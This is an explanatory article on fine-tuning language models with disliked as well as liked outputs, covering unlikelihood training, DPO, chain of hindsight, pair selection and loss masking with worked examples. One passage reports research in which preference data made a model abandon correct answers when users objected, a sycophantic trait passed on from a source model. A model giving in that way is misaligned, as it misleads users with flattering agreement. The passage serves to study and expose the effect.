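# Training language models on disliked outputs as well as liked ones: chain of hindsight, unlikelihood and related methods

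## What it means to train on a disliked output

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, usually good answers. This teaches it to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. Developers usually find good answers by collecting several and comparing them, so they end up with bad answers too. The methods described here also train the model on those bad answers.

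A liked output is an answer that a person or an automatic grader ranked above another answer to the same prompt, or marked right. A disliked output is one that was ranked lower or marked wrong. Some methods lower the probability of disliked text, which Wang, Wang and colleagues call negative learning in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2026). Other methods keep the disliked text in the training data and label it.

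### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability that token i comes next is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over every token j in the vocabulary, where z_i is the logit of token i.

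Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and has already written "The capital is". For simplicity, assume only three tokens could follow, with logits of 2.0 for "Sydney", 1.5 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Melbourne". The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which add up to 12.87. The probabilities are therefore 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so the model would answer wrongly more often than not.

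The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model opens its reply with "The capital is" one time in five, then "The capital is Sydney" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.57, or about 0.11, and "The capital is Canberra" has a probability of 0.07. Products over hundreds of tokens become tiny, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives the log-likelihood. The Sydney answer has a log-likelihood of about -2.2, and a value nearer zero means a more likely answer.

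Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-likelihood of the answers in a dataset. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that it uses the same loss as pretraining, except that the prompt's tokens carry none, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict questions. At each position the update raises the logit of the token that the dataset contains and lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability that token had. One step of size 1 on the three logits above, with "Canberra" as the target, takes "Canberra" from 0.35 to 0.63 and "Sydney" from 0.57 to 0.30. (A real step changes weights that all prompts share, so its effects are less tidy.)

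### What liked answers alone leave out

The simplest way to use ranked answers is to train only on the best ones. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this procedure, called rejection sampling, as generating several responses to each prompt, ranking them, fine-tuning on the top one or few, and discarding the rest. With eight responses per prompt and one winner, seven of every eight responses are generated and judged but never used for training. Filtering for correctness can also discard much of the data on hard problems. Of the 1,000 reasoning traces collected for *Hint Tuning* (2026), only 421 ended in the right answer.

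SFT on liked answers wastes the disliked ones. More seriously, its loss has no term for them, so it doesn't mark "Sydney" as a mistake. The probability of "Sydney" fell in the worked step only because probabilities must sum to one, and the probability of an acceptable rewording of "Canberra" would have fallen for the same reason.

Even that indirect pressure can fail for whole answers. Suppose SFT also raises the probability that the model opens with "The capital is" from 0.2 to 0.6. The Sydney answer now has a probability of 0.6 × 0.30, or 0.18, up from 0.11. Training on the liked answer alone has made the disliked one more likely because the two share most of their words.

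In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred replies in a dataset of human-ranked dialogues, and tracked the log-probability of the rejected replies during training. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies rose together, and the rejected replies sometimes became more likely than the preferred ones. They attributed this to the lack of a penalty on rejected replies. Shared wording and style would explain why the rejected replies became more likely at all, and a penalty is one way to make them less likely than the preferred ones.

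The established remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices as a score, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the score only approximates human judgement, developers usually penalise the trained model for drifting too far from a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. According to Lambert, RLHF differs from SFT in showing a model which responses to avoid, but it takes considerably more computing, data and time. Much of the interest in the methods below comes from the wish to show a model what to avoid without those extra demands.

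### Five uses for a disliked answer

For the same prompt, "The capital is Canberra" is the liked answer and "The capital is Sydney" is the disliked one. A developer who has both can use the disliked answer in four fairly natural ways and one odd one.

The baseline is to discard the disliked output. The model trains on the liked answer, Canberra, and the rejection of the disliked answer, Sydney, has no further influence. This takes little compute and is stable, so more complex methods have to perform better to be worth using.

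The developer can instead show the model the disliked answer with a label. In chain of hindsight, the training text might be "What is the capital of Australia? Bad: The capital is Sydney. Good: The capital is Canberra." Conditional training puts each answer in a separate example with its own label. Both methods use the ordinary loss for predicting text, with no term that lowers the probability of Sydney. The developer hopes the model will associate Sydney with "Bad" and Canberra with "Good", so that a prompt ending in "Good:" produces the right answer. Whether it does depends on how well the model has learned to use the label.

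A more direct method is to lower the answer's probability. The simplest version minimises the log-likelihood of the disliked answer, where SFT would maximise it. One such step of size 1 on the original three logits takes "Sydney" from 0.57 to 0.39, "Canberra" from 0.35 to 0.52 and "Melbourne" from 0.08 to 0.09. This is a good result, but nothing in the loss specifically favours Canberra. Most of the freed probability went to Canberra because it was already more likely than Melbourne. If Melbourne had been the more likely of the two, it would have gained most.

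Wang and colleagues say negative learning is hard to analyse because of this missing target and because the loss has no lower bound. The logarithm of 0.01 is -4.6 and that of one in a million is -13.8, so an optimiser can keep lowering the loss long after the answer has become practically impossible. The unlikelihood penalty, -log(1 - p), does have a lower bound of zero, which it reaches when p is zero.

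Comparing the model with a frozen reference copy helps the developer judge when a disliked answer's probability has fallen far enough. If the reference gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.57 and the trained model now gives it 0.06, the answer is already about ten times less likely, and training can push it down less strongly. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works this way using only disliked answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers, raising the probability of the liked one and lowering that of the disliked one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a loss that pushes hardest on the pairs the model orders most wrongly relative to its reference.

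A model can also be trained to imitate the disliked answer, unlabelled, as if it were a good one. This is plainly foolish when the answer is "Sydney", but less so when it is a long chain of reasoning that goes wrong somewhere, since most of the steps may be sound.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had one model write solutions to mathematics problems, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and fine-tuned other models on equal amounts of either right or wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, averaged 53.5% on mathematics tests after either kind of training. On general reasoning tests, which the training data did not cover, it scored 66.2% after training on wrong solutions and 51.4% after training on right ones. Across five models, the gap on those tests averaged 12 points. When the training solutions came from a general-knowledge exam and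 the tests were in mathematics, the gap shrank to about 2 points, and two of the five models did slightly better after training on right solutions.

Tian and colleagues credit the variety of the errors, which they think keeps the model from settling too early on a narrow template. Faulty marking may also be part of the reason. When they had another model classify the faults in 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions, it put 2,599 under "Evaluation System" and only 222 under calculation or logic. If the first category means what its name suggests, many of the solutions were counted as wrong more because of the marking than the mathematics.

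How useful wrong solutions are as training data depends on what they are compared with. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers could teach small models more than correct solutions written by people. They suggest that model-written text is closer to what the student model would produce anyway, and paraphrasing the human solutions with a model did make them better training data. But on Countdown, a puzzle about making a target number from a few given ones, Gemma-2-2B reached 16% after training on wrong model-written solutions and 36% after training on correct ones.

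Differences in sample size make some of this evidence hard to interpret. In *Hint Tuning*, training on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for training on only the 421 correct ones, but the full set was also larger and kept the long attempts at difficult problems. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) made a fairer comparison by replacing roughly 10,000 wrong traces with new correct ones, and got similar performance on general reasoning. So wrong reasoning can be about as useful as right reasoning for some purposes, but these results don't justify training a model to imitate short answers that contain only the mistake.

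### From dialogue systems to reasoning models

Negative learning for text generators began with small dialogue systems. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, wanted to stop such systems from producing abuse and from answering "I don't know" to nearly a third of all inputs. They compared their idea to how parents teach language, by giving a child good examples and also explaining that saying "I hate you" is impolite. Their procedure searched for inputs that made a trained model likely to produce a listed malicious sentence, then lowered that sentence's log-likelihood. They also had to continue some ordinary training on good text so that the model kept its original abilities.

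On a dataset of technical-support chats, the share of listed sentences that the search could trigger fell from 16.4% to zero. On a separate list of similar sentences not used in training, it fell from 12.6% to 2%, so the penalty carried over to related sentences. The model's fit to normal dialogue barely changed.

Later that year, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to repetition in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. When their model always chose its most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared in the context. A rule selected these tokens, without any human judgment. Welleck and colleagues cite He and Glass, and place both approaches in an older line of machine-learning methods that raise the scores of true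 examples and lower those of false ones.

Human rankings became prominent with chain of hindsight in February 2023. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) argued that a model trained only on well-rated answers may never learn to recognise and correct errors, and that RLHF, which uses all the ratings, depends on an imperfect reward and a difficult optimisation. They instead wrote the ratings into the training text and trained the model to predict tokens, as in pretraining. DPO followed in May 2023.

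Today negative learning is mostly used as part of larger procedures. In preference optimisation, it is the part of DPO that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. It is also the main component of unlearning, which tries to remove private, harmful or copyrighted material from a trained model, and where NPO is a common baseline. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, where a program checks the answers, includes it too.

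Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of that last sort, samples several answers to a problem, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, each pass gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets -0.58, so the model learns from both the passes and the failures.

Many checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) responds by training only on failures. On one set of programming problems, every solution that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were about a fifth of those that passed. Rewarding passes would therefore reward some bugs. The method instead lowers the probability of failed answers, and it skips any group of answers in which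 none passed, because the model has produced no better alternative for the probability to move to. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts averaged 52.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% before training.

Good and bad answers often have a lot in common, and *ResRL* (2026) warns that penalizing the bad ones more heavily may also suppress what they share with the good ones. It therefore weakens the penalty where the model's internal representation of a failed answer resembles that of successful ones. In the Australian example, this would mean penalizing "Sydney" more than "The capital is".

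## Choosing and ranking the outputs to train on

All of these methods start from answers sorted into better and worse, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent way to produce them. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from the model they were about to train. To make the answers differ, they drew each token from the model's own probabilities, excluding only the least likely tokens. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer. The developers used the highest-scoring answer as the liked one and the lowest-scoring answer as the disliked one, keeping up to two disliked answers when several tied for lowest. For safety prompts, the best answer had to score above 3 and lead the worst by at least 1, which stops a bad answer from becoming the liked one just because the others were worse. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times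 as long as the other, since a model trained on such pairs may simply learn to prefer longer or shorter answers.

A prompt yields a useful pair only if its answers differ in quality. If a program marks answers right or wrong and the model solves a problem with probability p, four samples include at least one of each with probability 1 - p^4 - (1 - p)^4. This is 0.88 when p is 0.5 but only 0.19 when p is 0.95, so most of the computation on easy problems produces nothing to compare. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, describes keeping problems whose solve rate falls within a set range, such as 20% to 60%, and then using a reward model to pick the best and worst answers.

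### People, programs and judge models

People can rank answers to almost any prompt, including requests for advice or a poem, where no program can check the answer. But human ranking is slow and expensive, and a preference dataset may need hundreds of thousands of comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run unit tests. This is cheap and consistent, but it doesn't assess the reasoning that led to the answer.

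Whether a solution is marked right or wrong may matter less than one would expect. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions to the same 3,500 mathematics problems. The untrained model scored about 71.1% on mathematics tests. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised this to 73.0%, and the least useful combination, preferring one wrong solution to another, still raised it to 71.9%. Even training the model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones helped a little. In a separate experiment, they had a judge model rate how well each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose ratings differed most did at least as well as training on all 16,500.

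When no program can check the answer, developers mostly use a judge model, and its mistakes end up in the training data. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several judges pairs of solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong. GPT-4.1 picked the right one 72.7% of the time, and Qwen3-4B 48.5%, which is about chance. A small reward model trained for the task reached 81.4%.

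Elaborate instructions to the judge don't seem to help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers that a judge had scored under six sets of instructions. Having the judge score each answer by itself from 0 to 9 raised the model's benchmark average from 34.0 to 43.5. The average reached only 41.5 when the judge saw two answers side by side, and 40.3 when the instructions added detailed guidelines and asked for explanations. They also found that a general-purpose judge produced better training data than a specialised reward model that had scored ten points higher on a standard test of reward models, so such tests are a poor guide to which judge to use.

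### Turning a ranking into pairs

Chain of hindsight can put several ranked answers into one training text, but DPO and similar methods need pairs. A ranking of n answers gives n(n - 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a judge scores four answers to the question about Australia's capital, giving 9 to "The capital is Canberra", 7 to "Canberra, I think", 3 to "The capital is Sydney" and 1 to "Australia is a country". This ranking gives six pairs.

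| Liked answer | Disliked answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | Canberra, I think | 2 |
| The capital is Canberra | The capital is Sydney | 6 |
| The capital is Canberra | Australia is a country | 8 |
| Canberra, I think | The capital is Sydney | 4 |
| Canberra, I think | Australia is a country | 6 |
| The capital is Sydney | Australia is a country | 2 |

Training on all six pairs from the four ranked answers uses every judgement, but the pair made of the two lowest-ranked answers teaches the model to prefer "The capital is Sydney" to the answer ranked below it. Keeping only the best and worst answers avoids this.

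Training on more pairs from the same prompts probably doesn't help much. The public dataset UltraFeedback has four answers to each of its 64,000 prompts, which allows six pairs per prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then to 383,000, nearly all the possible pairs. The larger sets brought no significant gain, and scores on three tests fell slightly. Adding new prompts did help.

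Several disliked answers per prompt may be more useful when each shows a different fault. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, training against three unwanted images per example worked better than training against one. Sets of three chosen only for their resemblance to the right image worked less well than more varied sets.

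Developers also have to decide how far apart the two answers' scores should be. He and colleagues got the best results when the liked answer led by 2 or 3 points. Those pairs averaged 1.3 points more on their benchmarks than pairs with a lead of 1, and 5.4 more than pairs with a lead of 4 or above. They also found that pairs whose liked answer scored at least 8 did far better than pairs whose liked answer scored 6 or less. In the table, these two rules would keep only the first pair, in which both answers are right, while pairing the best answer with the worst would keep only the third. Neither approach would keep the pair that corrects the mistake, Canberra over Sydney, so a developer who cares about a particular error may have to select pairs that correct it.

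Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found no such harm from a wide gap. They sorted five answers per prompt into tiers and trained on different combinations. When the liked answer was always the best one, changing the disliked answer from second-best to worst raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, from 33.6 to 36.5. When the disliked answer was always the worst one, improving the liked answer from second-worst to best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. This comparison isolates the gap better than the one by He and colleagues, which matched the number of pairs at each gap size but apparently not the liked answers. Both teams' results suggest putting effort into the liked answers first.

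### The model's own mistakes or another model's

The obvious source of disliked answers is the model about to be trained, because its own samples (on-policy data) show the mistakes it actually makes. Another model's answers (off-policy data) may contain mistakes that the model being trained would never make, but they can cost much less, and a developer can reuse them for every model they train.

In He and colleagues' tests, the best training pairs combined one of the model's own answers with one from another model, and either could be the liked one. These pairs beat pairs made only from the model's own answers by 2.6 points and pairs made only from other models' answers by 1.4. But when the liked answer always came from another model and the disliked one from the model itself, the average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9, slightly below the untrained model's 16.9. The researchers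 suggest that the model learned to tell the two sources apart by superficial features, and that DPO suppressed all of its own outputs.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found something similar when teaching models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. Each model first imitated correct programs by GPT-4o, then trained with DPO on new pairs. The liked answer in each pair was another correct GPT-4o program, and the disliked answer was a program that failed at least one unit test. Only the source of the failing programs varied.

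When the 14-billion-parameter student trained on failing programs from a 3-billion-parameter model as its disliked outputs, 62.6% of the programs it wrote passed their tests. With its own failures, the figure was 58.2%, or 59.6% if they came from before it had imitated GPT-4o. Continuing SFT on the liked programs alone gave 60.9%, so training on the student's own failures was worse than using no disliked programs. The same was true at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but not at 72 billion. Failures from every smaller model tried gave better results on this test than the student's own, and generating them took about 1% to 50% as much computing.

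If a weaker model's answers are usually worse, a developer can do without a judge and always treat the stronger model's answer as the liked one. *DCRM* (2025) notes that some preference datasets are labelled this way. The best such dataset in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used a 3-billion-parameter model for the liked answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the disliked ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning. Further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse, but the same reasoning was useful as the liked half of a pair when the developers paired it with a worse output.

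Two models' answers can differ in style as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if a stylistic feature appears in a share a of the liked model's answers and a share b of the disliked model's, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the liked answer with accuracy 1/2 + |a - b|/2. If the larger (liked) model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller (disliked) model in 30%, the accuracy is 75%. A model trained on these pairs can therefore get most of them right by learning to prefer bullet points.

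Length was one such shortcut in their data. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a dataset of many models' answers ranked by a judge, the liked answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. Training a small Olmo model on the judged dataset raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on answers from fixed pairs of models lowered that average by 0.1 points on average across pairs. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than fixed pairs for three of the four models they trained, but much worse results than the judged data.

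Fixed pairs can also pass on traits that nobody intended. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In about half of its DPO data, the liked answers came from Qwen3-32B and the disliked ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely to give in. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels swapped produced 0.6%. Testing the two source models would have revealed the problem, but reading the dataset would not have, because it contained no explicit examples of giving in.

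### Near misses and random wrong text

A near miss is a plausible wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. The argument for training against near misses is that a model already avoids absurd answers, so it should learn little from training against those. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested this in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* by varying the number and kind of wrong answers while keeping the right ones the same.

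Hamdan and Yuret trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on the same base model. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers, so the second adapter learned to give wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they scored each option by its log-likelihood under the right-answer adapter minus its log-likelihood under the wrong-answer adapter, and chose the option with the highest score. They call this a likelihood-ratio model, or Likra.

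One of their training questions is which substance is a compound. The right answer is "table salt", and "salt water" is close but wrong. Suppose the right-answer adapter gives "table salt" a log-likelihood of -2.0 and "salt water" -1.8. That adapter alone would choose "salt water". If the wrong-answer adapter gives them -3.0 and -1.2, subtracting these values gives scores of 1.0 and -0.6, so "table salt" is chosen.

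The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% with the right-answer adapter alone and 81.2% with both adapters. On HellaSwag, where the model picks how a short description continues, the corresponding scores were 83.2%, 84.7% and 96.3%. Two other models improved similarly.

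The gain on ARC came suddenly, as the number of wrong examples rose from 64 to 256. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight training updates and added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of right examples added less than 1 point on average. A few dozen wrong answers can hardly have taught the model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it already had the knowledge, and that the wrong examples helped it separate right answers from plausible wrong ones.

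They then removed the right examples by replacing the right-answer adapter with the untrained base model. The learning curve looked much the same, including the jump, and ended far above SFT on right answers.

They compared three versions of the wrong-answer adapter, trained on wrong options to the same question, wrong answers to other ARC questions, or unrelated text such as "is playing the piano". Accuracy was higher when the wrong answers were more plausible, but even unrelated text brought it to about 70%, above the 66.3% from right answers alone. This may be partly because subtracting a second log-likelihood discounts options that score well only because their words are common.

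The answer probabilities help explain the advantage of near misses. Training on right answers made those answers more likely but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. The adapter trained on wrong answers made the wrong answers more likely and the right ones less likely, although its training data contained no right answers.

These are large effects, but the experiment covers only multiple-choice questions, and a Likra model can't easily write text. The wrong-answer adapter also learns by imitation, and its scores are subtracted only when the answers are scored. The experiment therefore doesn't test how a model writes after training has lowered some of its own probabilities, which is where negative learning can go wrong. The wrong options in a test may also share patterns of wording, which an adapter could learn without getting any better at science. Hamdan and Yuret's results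 are good evidence that wrong answers contain useful information, but they don't show how to use it in a model that writes text.

### Generating plausible mistakes

Di and colleagues tried to use near misses in ordinary preference training. Plausible wrong reasoning is hard to produce on demand, because a model that reasons well tends to reach the right answer. They therefore trained a separate generator to be convincingly wrong, using what they call reverse GRPO, which keeps the GRPO algorithm but changes what earns the reward:

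- A solution in the wrong format gets -1.
- A well-formatted solution with the right answer gets w × C.
- A well-formatted solution with the wrong answer gets 1 + v × R + w × C.

R is a reward model's score for how sound the solution looks, and C is a judge's rating of its relevance, consistency, fluency and how well it follows instructions. Both run from 0 to 1, and v and w are fixed weights. The format rule prevents the generator from being "wrong" just by leaving out its answer.

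They then used DPO to further train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. The liked answers were each model's own correct solutions, and the disliked ones came from the generator. For comparison, they also ran DPO with ordinary wrong answers. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, recalculated because the published averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.

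| Model | RL only | RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | RL, then DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on plausible wrong answers beat training on ordinary ones by 0.9 to 5.0 points, but it beat RL alone by only 0.3 to 0.6. (The abstract gives a gain of 2.03 over RL-trained models, but that figure matches the comparison with a model that had also imitated wrong reasoning.) The gain over RL alone was also uneven. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.0% to 14.7%, about one more problem in thirty, while accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 39.9% to 36.4%. The clearer result is that training on plausible wrong answers mostly avoided the harm done by training on ordinary ones.

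The source of the disliked answers may also have contributed to the result. The plausible answers came from a separate generator, while the ordinary ones apparently came from the model in training. Cai and colleagues found that a model's own mistakes make poor disliked answers, whatever their quality.

Cai and colleagues also tested how closely a disliked answer has to match its prompt. Their 14-billion-parameter student scored 60.9% when the disliked answers were meaningless text of the same length, no better than with no disliked answers. It scored 62.0% with failing programs written for other prompts and 62.6% with failing programs written for the right prompt. So more than half of the gain came from the disliked text being code, rather than from its being a mistake on that particular problem.

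They also drew eight failing programs per prompt from the same small model and chose among them by the probability the student model assigned to each. Choosing less likely programs gave 63.1%, and choosing more likely ones gave 61.9%. An answer can look plausible to a grader without being likely under the model in training, so this result does not necessarily contradict the case for near misses. Near misses could also be riskier in DPO than in Likra, which uses separate adapters for right and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues give the example of a task that needs the largest number in a list, which is max(xs) in code. The wrong program max(0, max(xs)) contains the right one, so a penalty would also fall on the shared part. The wrong program min(xs) provides a cleaner contrast.

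For a model that has to write text, the evidence better supports using disliked outputs that are wrong but on topic, come from several other models, and don't repeat most of the liked answer.

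## Building a chain-of-hindsight example and masking its loss

Chain of hindsight keeps the ordinary loss for predicting text, so most of the method consists of writing the training text and choosing which of its tokens the model has to predict. Liu and colleagues describe both steps briefly, and their account of the second is inconsistent in ways that change what the model learns.

### Writing the sequence

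In the Australian example, the sequence consists of the prompt, "Bad:" and the Sydney answer, then "Good:" and the Canberra answer. It ends with an end-of-text token, from which the model learns to stop.

When the model predicts "Canberra", its context includes the prompt, the Sydney answer and that answer's label, whereas it predicts "Sydney" from only the prompt and "Bad:". Liu and colleagues expect that having the labelled bad answer in context will teach the model to correct errors.

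Chain of hindsight uses fixed templates to generate the feedback text from ratings, instead of asking people to comment on each answer in their own words. The templates vary by task, and the procedure picks one at random for each example. In the templates below, {positive} stands for the liked answer and {negative} for the disliked one.

| Order | Template |
|---|---|
| Liked answer first | A good summary: {positive}, a worse summary: {negative} |
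| Liked answer first | You are a helpful assistant: {positive}, you are an unhelpful assistant: {negative} |
| Disliked answer first | A bad answer is {negative}, a good answer is {positive} |

The word "worse" suits a pair in which both answers are acceptable. If a judge gave 9 points to "The capital is Canberra" and 7 to "Canberra, I think", labelling the second answer "bad" would teach the model to treat a right answer as a mistake. A developer who has scores as well as a ranking can choose labels that fit the scores.

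Three of the templates in the paper's appendix have their labels swapped. One reads "bad: {positive} good: {negative}", which would train the model to give the disliked answer when asked for a good one. This is probably a slip in the printed list, because the main text has the same labels in the right places. But a developer who copies the list would train the model on the swapped labels. If one in ten of the answers labelled "good:" were disliked ones, a model that fitted the data perfectly would respond to "good:" with a disliked answer about a tenth of the time.

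An example in the paper's introduction puts the judgement between the two answers: "{a subpar answer} is a less preferred answer compared with {an excellent answer}". The subpar answer therefore follows the prompt directly, with no label in front of it. Training the model to predict that answer teaches it to reply badly to ordinary questions, so the template is safe only if the first answer is excluded from the loss.

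Liu and colleagues write that more varied feedback text improves the model further. But in March 2023, about a month after the paper first appeared, they simplified the templates in their released code and reported similar performance, which suggests that the variety doesn't matter much.

### Asking for a good answer

At inference time, the developer puts the label for a liked answer after the prompt and lets the model continue. In the paper, this label is "Good". The chat program that Liu and colleagues released with their code adds "An helpful answer:" after the user's message. The label should match one from training, preferably character for character, because even an extra space at the end can change how the text splits into tokens.

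The prompt doesn't need to include a disliked answer at this point, because the model should have learned the difference between "Good:" and "Bad:" from the disliked answers in training.

For the model to respond reliably in use, when "Good:" comes immediately after the prompt, its training should include sequences in that form. A model trained only on sequences with the disliked answer first would have learned to write a good answer after reading a bad one, but in use it would have no bad answer to improve on.

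Sequences that start with the liked answer and examples with only one answer both help to fill this gap. By default, the released code makes four kinds of record: the liked answer alone (p), the disliked answer alone (n), the liked answer followed by the disliked one (pn), and the reverse (np). All four include feedback text. WebGPT, one of the three datasets Liu and colleagues trained on, has 19,578 human comparisons of answers to questions. One record of each kind per comparison would make 78,312 records.

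A developer can still include an earlier answer in the prompt when using the trained model. Liu and colleagues tried this with summaries, giving the model its own previous summary and asking for a better one. Such a prompt resembles a training sequence that puts the disliked answer first.

### The loss mask

A loss mask is a list with a one for every token the model is trained to predict and a zero for every token it only reads. Liu and colleagues give the feedback text zeros because, they write, training on it hinders generation when the model is used. For example, in a sequence with the liked answer first, the label "Bad:" comes straight after the good answer. A model trained to predict that label could finish a good reply and then go on to write "Bad:" and a bad reply.

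Write m_i for the mask value of token i, and p_i for the probability that the model gives that token after reading everything before it. The formula in the paper is then:

log p(x) = log (m_1 p_1 × m_2 p_2 × ... × m_n p_n)

Taken literally, this formula is useless. One masked token makes the whole product zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Liu and colleagues must have meant a sum in which a zero removes only its own token. Divided by the number of ones, M, and with the sign reversed so that lower is better, it becomes:

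loss = -(m_1 log p_1 + m_2 log p_2 + ... + m_n log p_n) / M

A masked token contributes nothing to this sum, but it stays in the text. The probability of "Canberra" still depends on the label "Good:" in front of it, even though the model is not trained to predict the label.

It is harder to tell which tokens should have a mask value of one, because Liu and colleagues describe the loss in three conflicting ways. They write that it covers all model-generated tokens and no others, which includes both answers and excludes the prompt. But they define the mask as one for every token outside the feedback text, which would include the prompt. In describing the training procedure, they say that they average the loss over the last answer, which would exclude both the prompt and the other answer.

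A very short sequence shows how much this choice matters. The prompt is "Australia's capital?", the disliked answer is "It's Sydney" and the liked one is "It's Canberra". The example uses invented probabilities, counts each word as one token and omits the end-of-text token.

| Token | Part | p | -log p | All but feedback | Both answers | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's | prompt | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
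| capital? | prompt | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad: | feedback | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It's | disliked answer | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney | disliked answer | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good: | feedback | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It's | liked answer | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canberra | liked answer | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only the feedback text is masked, the six remaining terms add up to 12.42 and the loss is their mean, 2.07. If only the two answers count toward the loss, their four terms add up to 2.51 and the loss is 0.63. If only the last answer counts, its two terms add up to 0.62 and the loss is 0.31. Losses from runs with different masks are therefore not comparable, and the lowest of these three doesn't indicate a better model.

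More importantly, the mask changes how training is divided among the prompt and the two answers. A training step raises the logit of each target token in proportion to 1 - p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token it expects gets only a small push. When both answers carry loss, the pushes are 0.7 and 0.5 for the disliked answer and 0.1 and 0.4 for the liked one. About 71% of the total therefore goes into teaching the model to write "It's Sydney" after "Bad:". The liked answer gets less because the model has already read a similar sentence before it. If the prompt carries loss too, it takes 53% of the total, and the liked answer's share falls to 14%. If only the last answer carries loss, the whole total goes to the liked answer.

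The imbalance can be even larger with real answers. If a disliked answer has 300 tokens and the liked one has 100, the disliked answer supplies three quarters of the terms in the loss sum. A developer who wants to keep both answers in the loss can average the loss over each answer separately, or give the disliked answer's tokens a weight below one.

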